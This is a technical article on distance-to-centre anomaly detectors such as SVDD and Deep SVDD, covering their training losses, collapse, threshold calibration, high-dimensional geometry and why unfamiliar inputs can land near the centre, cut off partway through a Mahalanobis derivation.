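# Distance-to-centre rules for detecting unfamiliar inputs: what they flag, what they miss, and whether a shell does better

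## How a distance-to-centre detector is trained and makes its decision

Anomaly detection is the task of picking out inputs that differ from a set of familiar ones, such as a fraudulent payment among ordinary payments or a photograph of a dog among photographs of cats. It is also called outlier detection, novelty detection or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Often, only familiar examples are available for training. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, give the standard example of machine monitoring, where readings from ordinary operation are easy to collect but a fault might destroy the machine. A one-class detector therefore learns from familiar data alone, and must then accept or flag kinds of input that were absent from its training.

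"Normal data" here means data of the same kind as the training set. The term does not refer to the Gaussian ("normal") distribution. A novel input comes from a different source or is of a different kind. The detector raises a false alarm when it flags a normal input, and it misses when it accepts a novel one.

Many one-class detectors use a distance rule. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns the input $x$ into a feature vector $\phi(x)$ of perhaps 32 or 128 numbers. The detector measures the distance from this vector to a fixed centre $c$ in the same space and raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold $R$. It therefore accepts inputs whose feature vectors fall inside a ball around $c$, which is why this is called a "ball rule". The rule sets no minimum distance, so an input whose feature vector lands exactly on the centre gets the lowest possible anomaly score, regardless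 of what the input shows.

Researchers usually compare detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also AUC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn novel input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly drawn normal one. Perfect separation gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the novel inputs tend to score as *more* familiar than the normal ones. Computing the AUROC requires labelled novel inputs, so the result depends on which novel inputs were chosen.

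### The smallest enclosing ball

The ball rule goes back to Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, who proposed drawing a sphere of minimal volume around the training data. Their fuller account is Tax and Duin (2004), *Support Vector Data Description*, and the method has kept that title's initials, SVDD. For training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it looks for a centre $a$ and radius $R$ that solve

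$$\min_{R,a,\xi}\; R^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_i - a\|^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0.$$

The slack variables $\xi_i$ let training points lie outside the ball, and the constant $C$ sets the penalty for this. Without them, the ball would have to contain every training point, and a single stray reading could enlarge it. The centre is a weighted average of a few training points, called support vectors, which lie on or outside the boundary.

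A plain ball fits many datasets badly, such as a banana-shaped cloud of points. SVDD therefore replaces inner products with a kernel function, which places the ball in an implicit feature space and lets its boundary bend in the original space. With the usual Gaussian kernel, a single width parameter controls how much the boundary bends. A very large width gives the rigid ball again, while a small width makes the boundary follow the data so closely that the method resembles density estimation. The kernel still has to suit the data, and the computation required by kernel methods grows at least with the square of the number of training points.

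### Deep SVDD

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, replaced the kernel with a neural network and trained the network itself to make the ball small. Their method, Deep SVDD, is the reference point for most later work on distance-to-centre detection. Write $d_i$ for the distance of the $i$-th training input's feature vector from the centre $c$. The simpler form of the method then minimises

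$$\frac{d_1^2 + \dots + d_n^2}{n} \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|W^1\|_F^2 + \dots + \|W^L\|_F^2\right)$$

over the network's weights $W^1, \dots, W^L$. The first term is the mean squared distance of the training inputs from the centre. The second is weight decay, a routine penalty on the squared size of the weights in each of the $L$ layers, with strength $\lambda$. After training, the anomaly score of a new input $x$ is its squared distance $\|\phi(x)-c\|^2$, computed with the final weights.

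Unlike the centre in SVDD, $c$ stays fixed during training. Before training starts, Ruff and colleagues run some training data once through the network and set $c$ to the mean of the outputs. Other choices of $c$ gave similar results, but a centre near the initial outputs made training faster and more stable. In their experiments, the network starts from the weights of an autoencoder trained to compress and reconstruct the same images.

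A second form, the soft-boundary variant, keeps an explicit radius $R$ and adjusts it along with the weights to minimise

$$R^2 \;+\; \frac{e_1 + \dots + e_n}{\nu n} \;+\; \text{weight decay},$$

where the excess $e_i$ is $d_i^2 - R^2$ for a training point outside the ball and zero for any other, and the weight decay is the same as before. Only points outside the ball now pay a penalty, and $\nu$, a number between 0 and 1, controls how many there are. Suppose $n_{\text{out}}$ training points lie outside. Shrinking $R^2$ by a small amount $\delta$ saves $\delta$ in the first term and costs $\delta\, n_{\text{out}}/(\nu n)$ in the second, so shrinking pays until $n_{\text{out}}$ reaches $\nu n$. With $\nu = 0.1$, about a tenth of the training points end up on or beyond the boundary.

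Neither loss includes novel inputs or a term that pushes them outwards. Ruff and colleagues expect novel inputs to land far out because the network can only pull the normal data together by extracting what those data have in common, which a novel input lacks. This is plausible, but the results are mixed. The experiments took one class of an image dataset as normal and the other nine as novel. On MNIST (handwritten digits), the simpler form of Deep SVDD reached an AUROC between 0.885 and 0.997, depending on the digit. On CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), its AUROC ranged from 0.759 for ships down to 0.508 for birds, which is barely above chance. Deep SVDD and the older kernel SVDD both averaged about 0.65 over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, although the kernel version had a small unfair advantage because Ruff and colleagues tuned its width on some labelled test images.

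They also trained the method on 780 photographs of stop signs and tested whether it would flag signs that an attacker had subtly altered to fool a classifier. The AUROC was 0.803, but the test included only 20 altered images. The images farthest from the centre included both altered signs and genuine ones that were badly cropped or seen from an odd angle, so a large distance can also indicate an unusual normal input.

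### Collapse

The network can trivially minimise the first term of the loss by mapping every input to $c$. All distances are then zero, and the detector cannot tell inputs apart. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and prove that, ignoring weight decay, three design choices can lead directly to it.

Three design choices can let the network reduce its loss by mapping every input to the centre $c$. The first is a trainable centre. If all weights are zero, the network gives the same output for every input, and moving $c$ to that output makes the loss zero. The centre is therefore fixed, and it must differ from the all-zero network's output. The second is a bias term, a constant that a layer adds to its weighted inputs. If one layer's weights are zero, its output depends only on the bias, and suitable values for the bias and the later layers make the network output $c$ for every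 input. The third is an activation function with a non-zero bound, such as the sigmoid, which levels off at 1. If some feature is positive for all inputs, a large enough weight on it brings the unit's output close to 1 for all of them, and that nearly constant output acts as a bias in the next layer.

So Deep SVDD leaves out bias terms and uses unbounded activations such as the ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. These restrictions limit which networks can be used, and they block the easy ways of mapping every input to the centre but don't guarantee that training will never find another. Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, restored the bias terms and instead penalised the network either for failing to predict random labels from the features or for letting the features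 in a training batch become too alike. At low learning rates, one or other penalty usually improved detection somewhat, but at rates of 0.01 and 0.1 both versions collapsed, as did standard Deep SVDD.

### Setting the threshold

The detector flags an input if its distance from the centre exceeds a threshold. Suppose an operator will accept false alarms on 5% of normal inputs. The operator sets aside 1,000 normal inputs that are not used in training, runs them through the trained encoder, and takes the 50th largest distance as the threshold. When a new normal input from the same source is ranked by distance with these 1,000, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places. Fifty of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 50/1,001, or just under 5%.

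That figure is an average over all the held-out sets the operator might have drawn. The true rate for the set they did draw is somewhat higher or lower. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), a paper on outlier tests that use ranks in this way, shows that this rate follows a Beta($\ell$, $n+1-\ell$) distribution, where $n$ is the number of held-out inputs and $\ell$ is the target rate times $n+1$, rounded down. In the example this is Beta(50, 951), which puts the true false-alarm rate between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of such held-out sets. With only 100 held-out inputs, the range would be 1.6% to 9.9%.

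The training inputs are a poor substitute for the held-out set because training specifically makes their distances small. New normal inputs will tend to land farther out, so a threshold at the 95th percentile of the training distances will flag more than 5% of them. In the extreme case, a network memorises its training set, maps all of it onto $c$, and flags almost every new input. Tax and Duin described a milder version of this problem in 2001, noting that test data can easily spread a little beyond the sphere that fits the training data, and that this can't be detected without test data. The parameter $\nu$ in soft-boundary Deep SVDD has the same limitation, since it controls the share of *training* points outside the ball.

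The held-out set must also be free of novel inputs, because their large distances would push the threshold outwards. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses why such contamination makes the test conservative. False alarms fall below the target rate, but the detector misses more novel inputs.

This procedure cannot be used to estimate how many novel inputs the detector will miss, because it never uses any. The 5% false-alarm rate would hold for any score, even a random one, but a detector that scored inputs at random would also flag only 5% of novel inputs and miss the other 95%. If the false-alarm rate stays at its target, an operator can conclude that the calibration worked and that the normal data have not drifted, as they might with a new camera or different lighting. Only tests on novel inputs can show whether the encoder separates them from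 normal ones.

### Why the smallest ball?

If misses can't be observed during training, we need another reason to prefer one accepting region to another, because accepting everything would avoid all false alarms. Tax and Duin write that a good description "covers all target data but includes no superfluous space", and their 2001 paper states the assumption that justifies this criterion.

If anomalies are spread uniformly over a bounded part of the space with volume $V$, a detector that accepts only inputs in a region $C$ within that part has a miss rate of $\text{vol}(C)/V$. Among regions that contain 95% of the normal data, and so give a 5% false-alarm rate, the one with the smallest volume therefore gives the lowest miss rate.

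Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) give the general solution in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*. The smallest region that holds a given share of the normal data is the region where their density exceeds some cut-off. If a region includes a sparse patch and leaves out a denser one with the same share of the data, swapping the two reduces the region's volume without changing the share it holds. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the smallest region with 95% of the data is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. The half-line below 1.645 also holds 95%, but it is infinitely long.

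The review describes the uniform distribution as a default, uninformative prior on anomalies, and notes that papers often leave such assumptions unstated, even though detectors depend on them. The argument needs care when applied to Deep SVDD, because a ball is the smallest region only when the dense part of the data fills a ball. Otherwise, the ball also includes sparse or empty space, possibly at its centre. Volume also depends on the space where it is measured. Deep SVDD shrinks a ball in a feature space that training creates, and anomalies that were uniform over all possible images need not be uniform over feature vectors.

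Anomalies that cluster are the more serious problem. If the encoder maps a whole family of novel inputs to one spot inside the ball, the detector misses all of them, and shrinking the ball helps only if it leaves that spot outside. The minimum-volume argument averages over anomalies everywhere, so it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch anomalies from a particular source.

### The one-sided rule in current use

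*Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) starts from Deep SVDD and still uses the rule in its original form, restated as a sign test. An input counts as normal if its score is zero or below, meaning it lies on or inside the sphere.

Radar is a natural application because radar engineers already design detectors around a constant false-alarm rate. A receiver has to find a target's echo among thermal noise and clutter (such as reflections from forest or waves), and classical detectors do this by estimating the statistics of the noise. In *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection*, Pinsolle, Rouzoumka and colleagues (2026) trained SVDD and Deep SVDD on 5,000 simulated returns without a target. They ignored the radius that SVDD produces and set the threshold at the distance exceeded by 1% of the returns in a separate target-free set, which is the held-out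 calibration described above with a lower allowed false-alarm rate.

With Gaussian clutter, both methods beat the classical adaptive detector that Pinsolle and colleagues chose for comparison, most clearly for strong echoes. With heavier-tailed clutter plus thermal noise, they beat it only at signal-to-noise ratios above about 11 decibels and did worse below that. This crossover falls within the 10 to 15 decibels at which operational radars typically work. Detection was also weaker for targets with almost no velocity towards or away from the radar, a known hard case. All the data were synthetic, and the targets were signals added to the same kind of noise the detectors had trained on, so a strong target moves the input away from the normal data.

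Cao, Dang and Vo (2026), in *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD*, seek a p-value for the hypothesis that a flagged input is really normal. The detector flags only inputs that already look extreme, so an ordinary test comparing a flagged input with a reference set of normal ones gives significant results far too often when the input is normal.

Their remedy is to compute the p-value conditional on the alarm. The test statistic is the sum of the absolute differences between the flagged input and the average of the reference inputs, taken over the coordinates of the original input space. The method varies the data along a single line on which only this statistic changes, and finds the stretches where Deep SVDD would still raise the alarm and each coordinate difference would keep its sign. These stretches can be computed because a network of ReLU-type units is piecewise linear. On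 each piece, the squared distance to the centre is a quadratic function of position along the line, so finding where it exceeds the threshold means solving a quadratic inequality. A Gaussian distribution truncated to those stretches gives the p-value. Exactly 5% of the normal inputs that the detector wrongly flags then get a p-value of 0.05 or less.

The guarantee assumes that every normal reference input is the same underlying signal plus Gaussian noise with a known or separately estimated covariance. This strong assumption is reasonable for repeated readings from one sensor but hard to believe for photographs of different cars. Cao and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the *training* scores. The p-values are valid for any fixed threshold, but this choice leaves the first-stage alarm rate uncontrolled. The second stage receives only flagged inputs. The algorithm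 returns "not selected as anomalous" for anything inside the threshold, so a novel input near the centre never gets a p-value.

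## Why the middle of the ball can hold no familiar data

When inputs have a hundred features, nearly all the normal ones can lie at about the same distance from the centre, with none in the middle. Treating the centre as the most familiar place makes sense if normal inputs crowd around it and thin out with distance, as they would with a single feature.

### Distances in a high-dimensional Gaussian

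The standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions shows this most clearly. Each of its $d$ coordinates is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. At distance $r$ from the mean, its density is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, so it is highest at the mean and falls in every direction. The squared distance of a sample $z$ from the mean is

$$\|z\|^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_d^2.$$

Each term has mean 1 and variance 2. The terms are independent, so their variances add, and the sum has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. For $d=100$ the squared distance is 100, give or take 14, which puts the sample about 10 from the mean. A sample can land near the mean only if almost all of its 100 coordinates are small at once.

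The spread of the distance $r$ hardly depends on $d$. Near $r=\sqrt d$, a change of $\sqrt{2d}$ in $r^2$ corresponds to a change of about $\sqrt{2d}/(2\sqrt d) \approx 0.71$ in $r$. As $d$ grows, the samples therefore lie farther from the centre, in a layer of roughly constant thickness. Mathematicians call this layer the Gaussian annulus, and papers on anomaly detection often compare it to a soap bubble.

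Few samples fall near the mean, even though the density is highest there, because there is far more volume farther out. For $d=100$, the density at the mean is $e^{50}$ times the density at distance 10, or about $5\times10^{21}$ times. But the volume of a thin layer at distance $r$ grows as $r^{d-1}$, so a layer at distance 10 has $10^{99}$ times the volume of an equally thin one at distance 1. The share of samples at distance $r$ is proportional to $r^{d-1}e^{-r^2/2}$, which peaks at $\sqrt{d-1}$, or 9.95 here.

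Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Orthogonal Hypersphere Compression for Anomaly Detection*, use this geometry to argue against the ball rule. They start from a bound derived from a lemma by the statisticians Béatrice Laurent and Pascal Massart. For any $t\ge 0$,

$$P\left(\|z\| \ge \sqrt{d-2\sqrt{dt}}\right) \ge 1-e^{-t}.$$

With $d=100$ and $t=3$, the radius is $\sqrt{100-2\sqrt{300}} \approx 8.08$, and at least 95% of samples lie beyond it. This bound is conservative, since the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which puts about 99.7% of samples beyond 8.08. The bound is of little use in low dimension, because the expression under the outer root is positive only when $t < d/4$. For $d=10$, the guaranteed share stays below about 92% and approaches that limit only as the radius shrinks to zero.

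Zhang and colleagues also simulated the distances. The last column below shows the 1% quantile of these distances divided by the 99% quantile. This ratio is the radius of the nearly empty middle as a fraction of the ball's radius.

| Dimension $d$ | 1% quantile | Median | 99% quantile | 1% ÷ 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 2.59 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 1.60 | 3.05 | 4.83 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 8.38 | 9.97 | 11.60 | 0.72 |
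| 500 | 20.70 | 22.33 | 24.02 | 0.86 |

In one dimension, some samples lie almost at the centre. In 100 dimensions, 98% of samples lie at distances between 8.38 and 11.60 from the centre, and only 1% are closer.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a point whose features are all close to zero is very different from the training data and should count as abnormal, but this depends on how we measure difference. In 100 dimensions, two independent samples are typically about $\sqrt{200}\approx 14$ apart, while each is only about 10 from the mean. The mean is therefore closer to a typical sample than another typical sample is, and it also has the highest density. It is unusual because its distance from the mean is zero, while nearly all samples are about 10 away. Typicality tests, discussed later, rely on the same distinction.

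### From Gaussian samples to learned features

A trained encoder's feature vectors need not follow a Gaussian distribution. Zhang and colleagues extend the bound by assuming that some function $f$ turns these vectors into samples from a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. They also assume that $f$ is $\eta$-Lipschitz, so it never stretches the distance between two points by more than a factor of $\eta$, and that it maps the detector's centre $c$ to within $\epsilon$ of the Gaussian's mean.

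The proof takes three steps. By the bound above, $f(z)$ lies at least $\sqrt{d-2\sqrt{dt}}$ from the Gaussian's mean with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$. It therefore lies at least that distance minus $\epsilon$ from $f(c)$. Since $f$ stretches the distance between $z$ and $c$ by at most $\eta$, the original distance satisfies

$$\|z-c\| \ge \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\sqrt{d-2\sqrt{dt}}-\epsilon\right)$$

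with the same probability.

The proof is correct, but a suitable $f$ may not exist. If an encoder maps a tenth of the normal inputs to a single point, $f$ also sends them to a single point, but a Gaussian never puts a tenth of its samples on one point. Mapping so many inputs to one point would be a partial form of the collapse that Ruff and colleagues tried to prevent in Deep SVDD. A suitable $f$ also doesn't exist if the feature vectors lie on a surface with fewer than $d$ dimensions, because no Lipschitz function can spread such a surface over all $d$ dimensions. This could easily happen when the normal data vary in only a few ways.

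Where $f$ exists, a large $\eta$ weakens the bound in proportion. With $d=100$, $t=3$ and $\epsilon=0$, the guaranteed distance is 8.08 for $\eta=1$ but only 0.08 for $\eta=100$. The smaller distance is harmless if the encoder has simply shrunk all the features by the same factor, because the outer radius shrinks too and the empty middle fills the same fraction of the ball.

Uneven shrinking is a bigger problem. Suppose 99 independent Gaussian features have a standard deviation of 1 and the hundredth has one of 0.01. The obvious choice of $f$ divides each feature by its standard deviation, so it stretches the last direction a hundredfold and has $\eta=100$. The bound then guarantees a distance of only 0.08, although the samples still lie about 10 from the centre. The bound also sets no upper limit on the distances, so it can't show how much of the ball is empty. Measuring the distances for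 a particular encoder is an easier way to find out than looking for $f$ and estimating $\eta$.

In *ResAD++*, Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeat the Gaussian argument for a detector that inspects industrial and medical images. They note that in 256 dimensions almost every Gaussian sample lies outside a ball of radius 1. That is true of a standard Gaussian, whose samples lie about 16 from the mean, but their encoder's features are on a different scale. The training loss pushes normal features into a thin shell with an outer radius of at most 0.4, measured by their distance function, and an inner radius 99% of the outer one. The shell therefore comes from training, and the Gaussian bound does not explain its position or thickness.

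### How much room there is in the middle

The volume of a ball in $d$ dimensions is proportional to $r^d$. In the simulation with $d=100$, the inner ball of radius 8.38 therefore fills

$$\left(\frac{8.38}{11.60}\right)^{100} \approx 7\times10^{-15}$$

of the ball of radius 11.60. Its radius is 72% as large, yet it has almost none of the volume. Even in 10 dimensions, the same calculation gives about 0.000016. If anomalies were uniform over the outer ball, as the minimum-volume argument for the ball rule assumes, practically none would fall in the middle.

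In 100 dimensions, there are two ways to use an extra 1% of false alarms. Flagging everything inside the 1% quantile removes a fraction $7\times10^{-15}$ of the accepted volume, while moving the outer threshold from the 99% to the 98% quantile removes about 83% of it, so an inner threshold is a very poor use of false alarms against uniform anomalies.

Zhang and colleagues use volume to argue the other way. They define the density of an accepting region as the number of normal training points per unit of volume, and regard a denser region as more reliable. Suppose that all the training points lie between an inner radius $r_{\min}$ and an outer radius $r_{\max}$. Leaving out the inner ball then multiplies the density by

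$$\kappa = \frac{1}{1-(r_{\min}/r_{\max})^d}.$$

With a radius ratio of 0.99, $\kappa$ is about 10.5 in 10 dimensions and about 2.5 in 50 dimensions. With a ratio of 0.9, it is only about 1.01 in 50 dimensions. For a fixed ratio, the gain disappears as the dimension rises, even though high dimension was the reason for expecting an empty middle.

The ratios in these examples are also much higher than a Gaussian would give. In 50 dimensions, the simulated 1% and 99% quantiles have a ratio of 0.63, which makes $\kappa$ indistinguishable from 1. A ratio of 0.99 requires training that squeezes the data into a very thin layer, as *ResAD++* tries to do. It uses a smoothed distance, in which 0.4 corresponds to an ordinary length of 0.98. At that radius, its two radii would give a $\kappa$ of about 1.3 in 256 dimensions.

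Density is a questionable measure of reliability. Xiao, Sun and Fan (2023), in *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection*, calculate it for several accepting regions and get infinity for the surface of a sphere, because it has no volume. A thinner region that still holds the training points always has a higher density, even if new normal inputs fall just outside it.

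Zhang and colleagues also point out that data becomes sparse in high dimensions. A thousand points in a ball of radius 5 average about 12.7 per unit of area in two dimensions, 0.06 per unit of volume in five, and less than 0.0001 in ten. Their warning about drawing boundaries in high dimensions is fair, but the outer layer is almost as sparse as the whole ball because it has nearly all the volume.

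The middle can still matter if anomalies cluster there. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 normal samples from a standard Gaussian in 16 dimensions and three groups of outliers with variances of 0.1, 1 and 5 in each direction. They drew the coordinates of each group's mean at random between 0 and 1. From these settings, we calculate typical distances from the normal mean of about 2.6, 4.6 and 9.2, compared with 4 for the normal samples. An outer threshold catches most of the group at 9.2 but accepts the group at 2.6, which is closer to the mean than nearly all the normal data.

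That group is near the centre because the simulation put it there. In high dimension, the gap in the middle is a weakness of the ball rule only if the encoder maps novel inputs into it. Neither the distance bound nor the volume calculation shows whether it does.

### When the middle is not empty

The squared distance concentrates when it is a sum of many independent terms of similar size. Real features often don't meet these conditions. *Transfer Learning Gaussian Anomaly Detection by Fine-tuning Representations* (2021) points out that the Deep SVDD loss implicitly treats features as independent Gaussians with equal variance, while studies of convolutional networks have found strong correlations between features.

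For Gaussian features, we can calculate the effect of correlations and unequal variances. Rotate the feature space so that the features become uncorrelated, and let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ be their variances. The squared distance from the mean then has mean $\sum\lambda_i$ and variance $2\sum\lambda_i^2$. Its relative spread is the same as for a standard Gaussian with

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum\lambda_i^2}$$

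dimensions. If ten directions have variance 1 and ninety have variance 0.01, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is about 12, so the 100-dimensional vectors spread out in distance much as 12-dimensional ones would. If one direction dominates completely, the distances behave as in the first row of the table and the middle is the most crowded part of the ball.

Equal variances and zero correlation don't guarantee an empty middle either. Suppose each input's feature vector is a standard Gaussian sample multiplied by a random factor, the same for all its features, perhaps because high-contrast images produce longer vectors. The features are still uncorrelated and equally variable, but the distance now scales with the factor, so inputs with a small factor land near the centre. Zhang and colleagues add a layer to their encoder that makes the features uncorrelated and equal in scale, but this doesn't remove a shared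 factor.

Training can also fill the middle. The simpler Deep SVDD loss pulls in even training points that are already close to the centre, so nothing in it favours a shell. Shrinking all distances equally would preserve the gap, but the loss doesn't require that. The soft-boundary form does less to pull points all the way in.

A ball can also have large holes in low dimension, for reasons unrelated to the soap bubble. Xiao and colleagues used Deep SVDD to map the Thyroid dataset, a small table of medical measurements, to two dimensions, and the resulting circle contained a large empty region. Deep SVDD's loss does nothing to spread the data evenly around the centre.

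### Distances measured in real encoders

The squared Mahalanobis distance rescales each direction by the spread of the familiar data, which removes the effect of unequal variances and correlations. As *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) notes, this distance follows the chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom if the features are Gaussian. Comparing measured distances with that distribution therefore tests the Gaussian assumption.

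How well a Gaussian fits the features differs between networks. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) examined image classifiers, including SwinV2-B, which has 1,024 features. A Gaussian model predicts that SwinV2-B's feature norms (distances from the origin) vary little around their mean, but the real norms departed strongly from this. Centred features from SwinV2-B and DeiT3 also had much heavier tails than a Gaussian, while the norms of ViT-augreg were roughly as predicted. In *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers* (2023), the quantiles of the squared distances for a standard convolutional network differed from the chi-squared quantiles by an average of 3.540 on CIFAR-10 and 4.479 on CIFAR-100, where a perfect Gaussian would give zero. All these networks were trained to classify, however, and a one-class loss may shape the features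 differently.

Researchers mostly use histograms of distance from one-class encoders to examine the outer tail. In *Time-domain anomalies in solar and stellar flares*, Belov, Kolotkov and colleagues (2026) trained soft-boundary Deep SVDD with 64 features on simulated brightness curves of flares. They plotted each curve's distance as a multiple of the radius $R$, which they set at the 90th percentile of the training distances. They fitted a curve to the distances beyond $R$ and used it to grade how anomalous a flare is. Any flare inside $R$ counts as normal, however close to the centre it lies. *Learning Normal Patterns in Musical Loops* (2025) plots distances from Deep SVDD models on a logarithmic frequency scale to make the tails visible, and marks only an upper threshold.

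Zhang and colleagues give the most direct evidence about the middle of the ball, using COX2, a benchmark of 467 graphs. When they trained the encoder separately and then kept it fixed, most graphs lay close to the decision boundary, as expected from the soap-bubble picture. When they trained the encoder jointly with their one-ball detector, many graphs moved closer to the centre. Some anomalous graphs also fell near the centre, which they present as a real case of the flaw in the ball rule.

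But the example shown has only four features. In four dimensions, about 98% of samples from a standard Gaussian lie between 0.54 and 3.64 from the centre, so normal samples can fall close to it, and high dimension can't be the reason for the misses. The misses show that anomalies can land close to the centre of a trained encoder's output, even where the Gaussian argument predicts no large gap.

An operator can check whether an encoder leaves the middle empty by using the held-out normal inputs that set the threshold. The 1% quantile of their distances to the centre, divided by the 99% quantile, gives a ratio to compare with the table. A ratio around 0.7 means the middle is nearly empty of normal data, as in a 100-dimensional Gaussian. If the ratio is near zero, normal inputs reach the centre and an inner threshold would flag some of them.

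## Why unfamiliar inputs may land near the centre

Novel inputs can land near the centre for a systematic reason. An encoder that finds few familiar patterns in an input may produce only weak features, and a vector of weak features is short, so it lies close to the origin. If the centre is also close to the origin, the novel input looks normal.

### From missing patterns to short vectors

Training tunes the units of an encoder to patterns that help with the training task, such as fur or the rim of a wheel. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, each unit measures how well every patch matches its pattern. The ReLU sets negative responses to zero, and the last stage averages the results over the image. A large feature value therefore means that the image matched a learned pattern. Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2023) explain in *T2FNorm* that an input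 without these patterns produces weak features and a short feature vector.

Suppose an encoder has 100 features. A normal input that raises 25 of them to 1 and leaves the others at 0 has a feature norm of $\sqrt{25}=5$. A novel input that raises only four features to 1 has a norm of 2.

Thomas Dietterich and Alexander Guyer named a broader version of this idea the familiarity hypothesis. It holds that detectors built on trained networks respond mostly to the absence of familiar patterns and hardly at all to new ones. If so, a photograph of a cat beside an unknown machine could easily pass as familiar, because the cat activates the usual features and the machine may add nothing.

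In networks with bias terms, the biases also dominate when the signal is weak, so the output hardly depends on the input. Katie Kang and colleagues found that network outputs often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data, and that this constant is often close to the one that would minimise the average training loss.

In Deep SVDD, the constant output with the lowest loss is the centre $c$. An encoder that reverted to this constant would map its least familiar inputs onto the centre, where a distance rule would treat them as normal. This is only a possibility, because the loss depends on where normal inputs land and doesn't fix the output for a weak signal. Standard Deep SVDD also has no bias terms. In a network made only of bias-free linear or convolutional layers and ReLUs, the output approaches the origin as the signal vanishes, and the centre must lie somewhere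 else.

### Short vectors need not be central

The feature norm measures distance from the origin, while the ball rule measures distance from $c$. For a feature vector $z$, the two are linked by

$$\big|\,\|c\|-\|z\|\,\big| \;\le\; \|z-c\| \;\le\; \|c\|+\|z\|.$$

When $z$ is very short, both bounds are close to $\|c\|$. The ball rule therefore accepts very short vectors if the centre's distance from the origin is below the threshold $R$, and flags them if it is above.

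A two-dimensional example shows how much the position of the centre matters. Suppose first that all normal feature vectors lie close to $(4,0)$, which is also the centre, and that the threshold is 2. Now suppose instead that the normal data contain two equally common kinds of input, one with vectors close to $(4,0)$ and the other close to $(0,4)$. The centre is now their mean, $(2,2)$, and the threshold must exceed 2.83 to admit either kind, so we set it to 3.2.

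| Feature vector | Feature norm | Distance to $(4,0)$ | Distance to $(2,2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, $(4,0)$ | 4.00 | 0.00 | 2.83 |
| Normal in the second case only, $(0,4)$ | 4.00 | 5.66 | 2.83 |
| Novel and short, $(0.5,0.5)$ | 0.71 | 3.54 | 2.12 |
| Novel and long, $(4,1)$ | 4.12 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| Novel and long, $(3,3)$ | 4.24 | 3.16 | 1.41 |

With one kind of normal data, the detector flags the short vector but accepts $(4,1)$, which has almost the same norm as a normal vector. With two kinds, it accepts all three novel vectors and scores each as more familiar than the normal ones. The short vector passes because the mean of two separate groups lies between them, closer to the origin than either group. The vector $(3,3)$ passes for the same reason, although it is the longest in the table.

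This gives Deep SVDD some protection. Its centre $c$ stays at a fixed distance $\|c\|$ from the origin while training pulls the normal vectors towards it. Once the radius $R$ falls below $\|c\|$, the detector flags an input that activates no features. An operator can check this by comparing $R$ with $\|c\|$ after training, although the check covers only inputs whose features are all close to zero.

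A classifier's confidence treats short vectors in the opposite way. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, write the classifier's output scores, leaving out the bias, as

$$W^\top z = \|z\|\,\big(W^\top \hat z\big), \qquad \hat z = \frac{z}{\|z\|},$$

where $W$ holds the weights of the last layer. A short vector makes all these scores small, so the classifier is unsure, and a detector that relies on confidence flags the input. A distance rule with a centre near the origin would accept the same vector. Evidence that novel inputs have short vectors can therefore be good news for one detector and bad news for the other.

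### Shrinking the features of novel images

The clearest experiment on short vectors comes from *Mahalanobis++*, which tests 44 public image classifiers. The normal data are ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes. The novel images come from five other datasets, including NINCO, which contains no images from ImageNet's classes.

The detector has a centre for every class. It computes the mean feature vector $\mu_k$ of each class $k$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records the spread of the features around their class means and is the same for all classes. The anomaly score of an input is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean,

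$$s(x)=\min_k\,\big(\phi(x)-\mu_k\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\mu_k\big).$$

On SwinV2-B, the anomaly score rises with the length of the feature vector (its norm), whether the image is normal or novel. A novel image with a short vector therefore gets a low score. A ConvNeXt network and a vision transformer pre-trained with CLIP, a method that matches images with captions, show the same pattern.

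A correlation alone would not show that short vectors cause the low scores, so *Mahalanobis++* also changes the norms directly. It multiplies the feature vector of every NINCO image by a factor $\alpha$, which changes its length but not its direction, and leaves the features of the normal images unchanged. The detector catches every novel image at $\alpha=2$ but misses all of them from about $\alpha=0.5$ down to $\alpha=0$, where their feature vectors are zero, so for this classifier it treats the region around the origin as normal.

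This is odd if one pictures each class as a tight cluster around its mean, but the high dimension makes it less surprising. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a training image from its own class mean, averaged over the whole training set, is

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma\big)=d,$$

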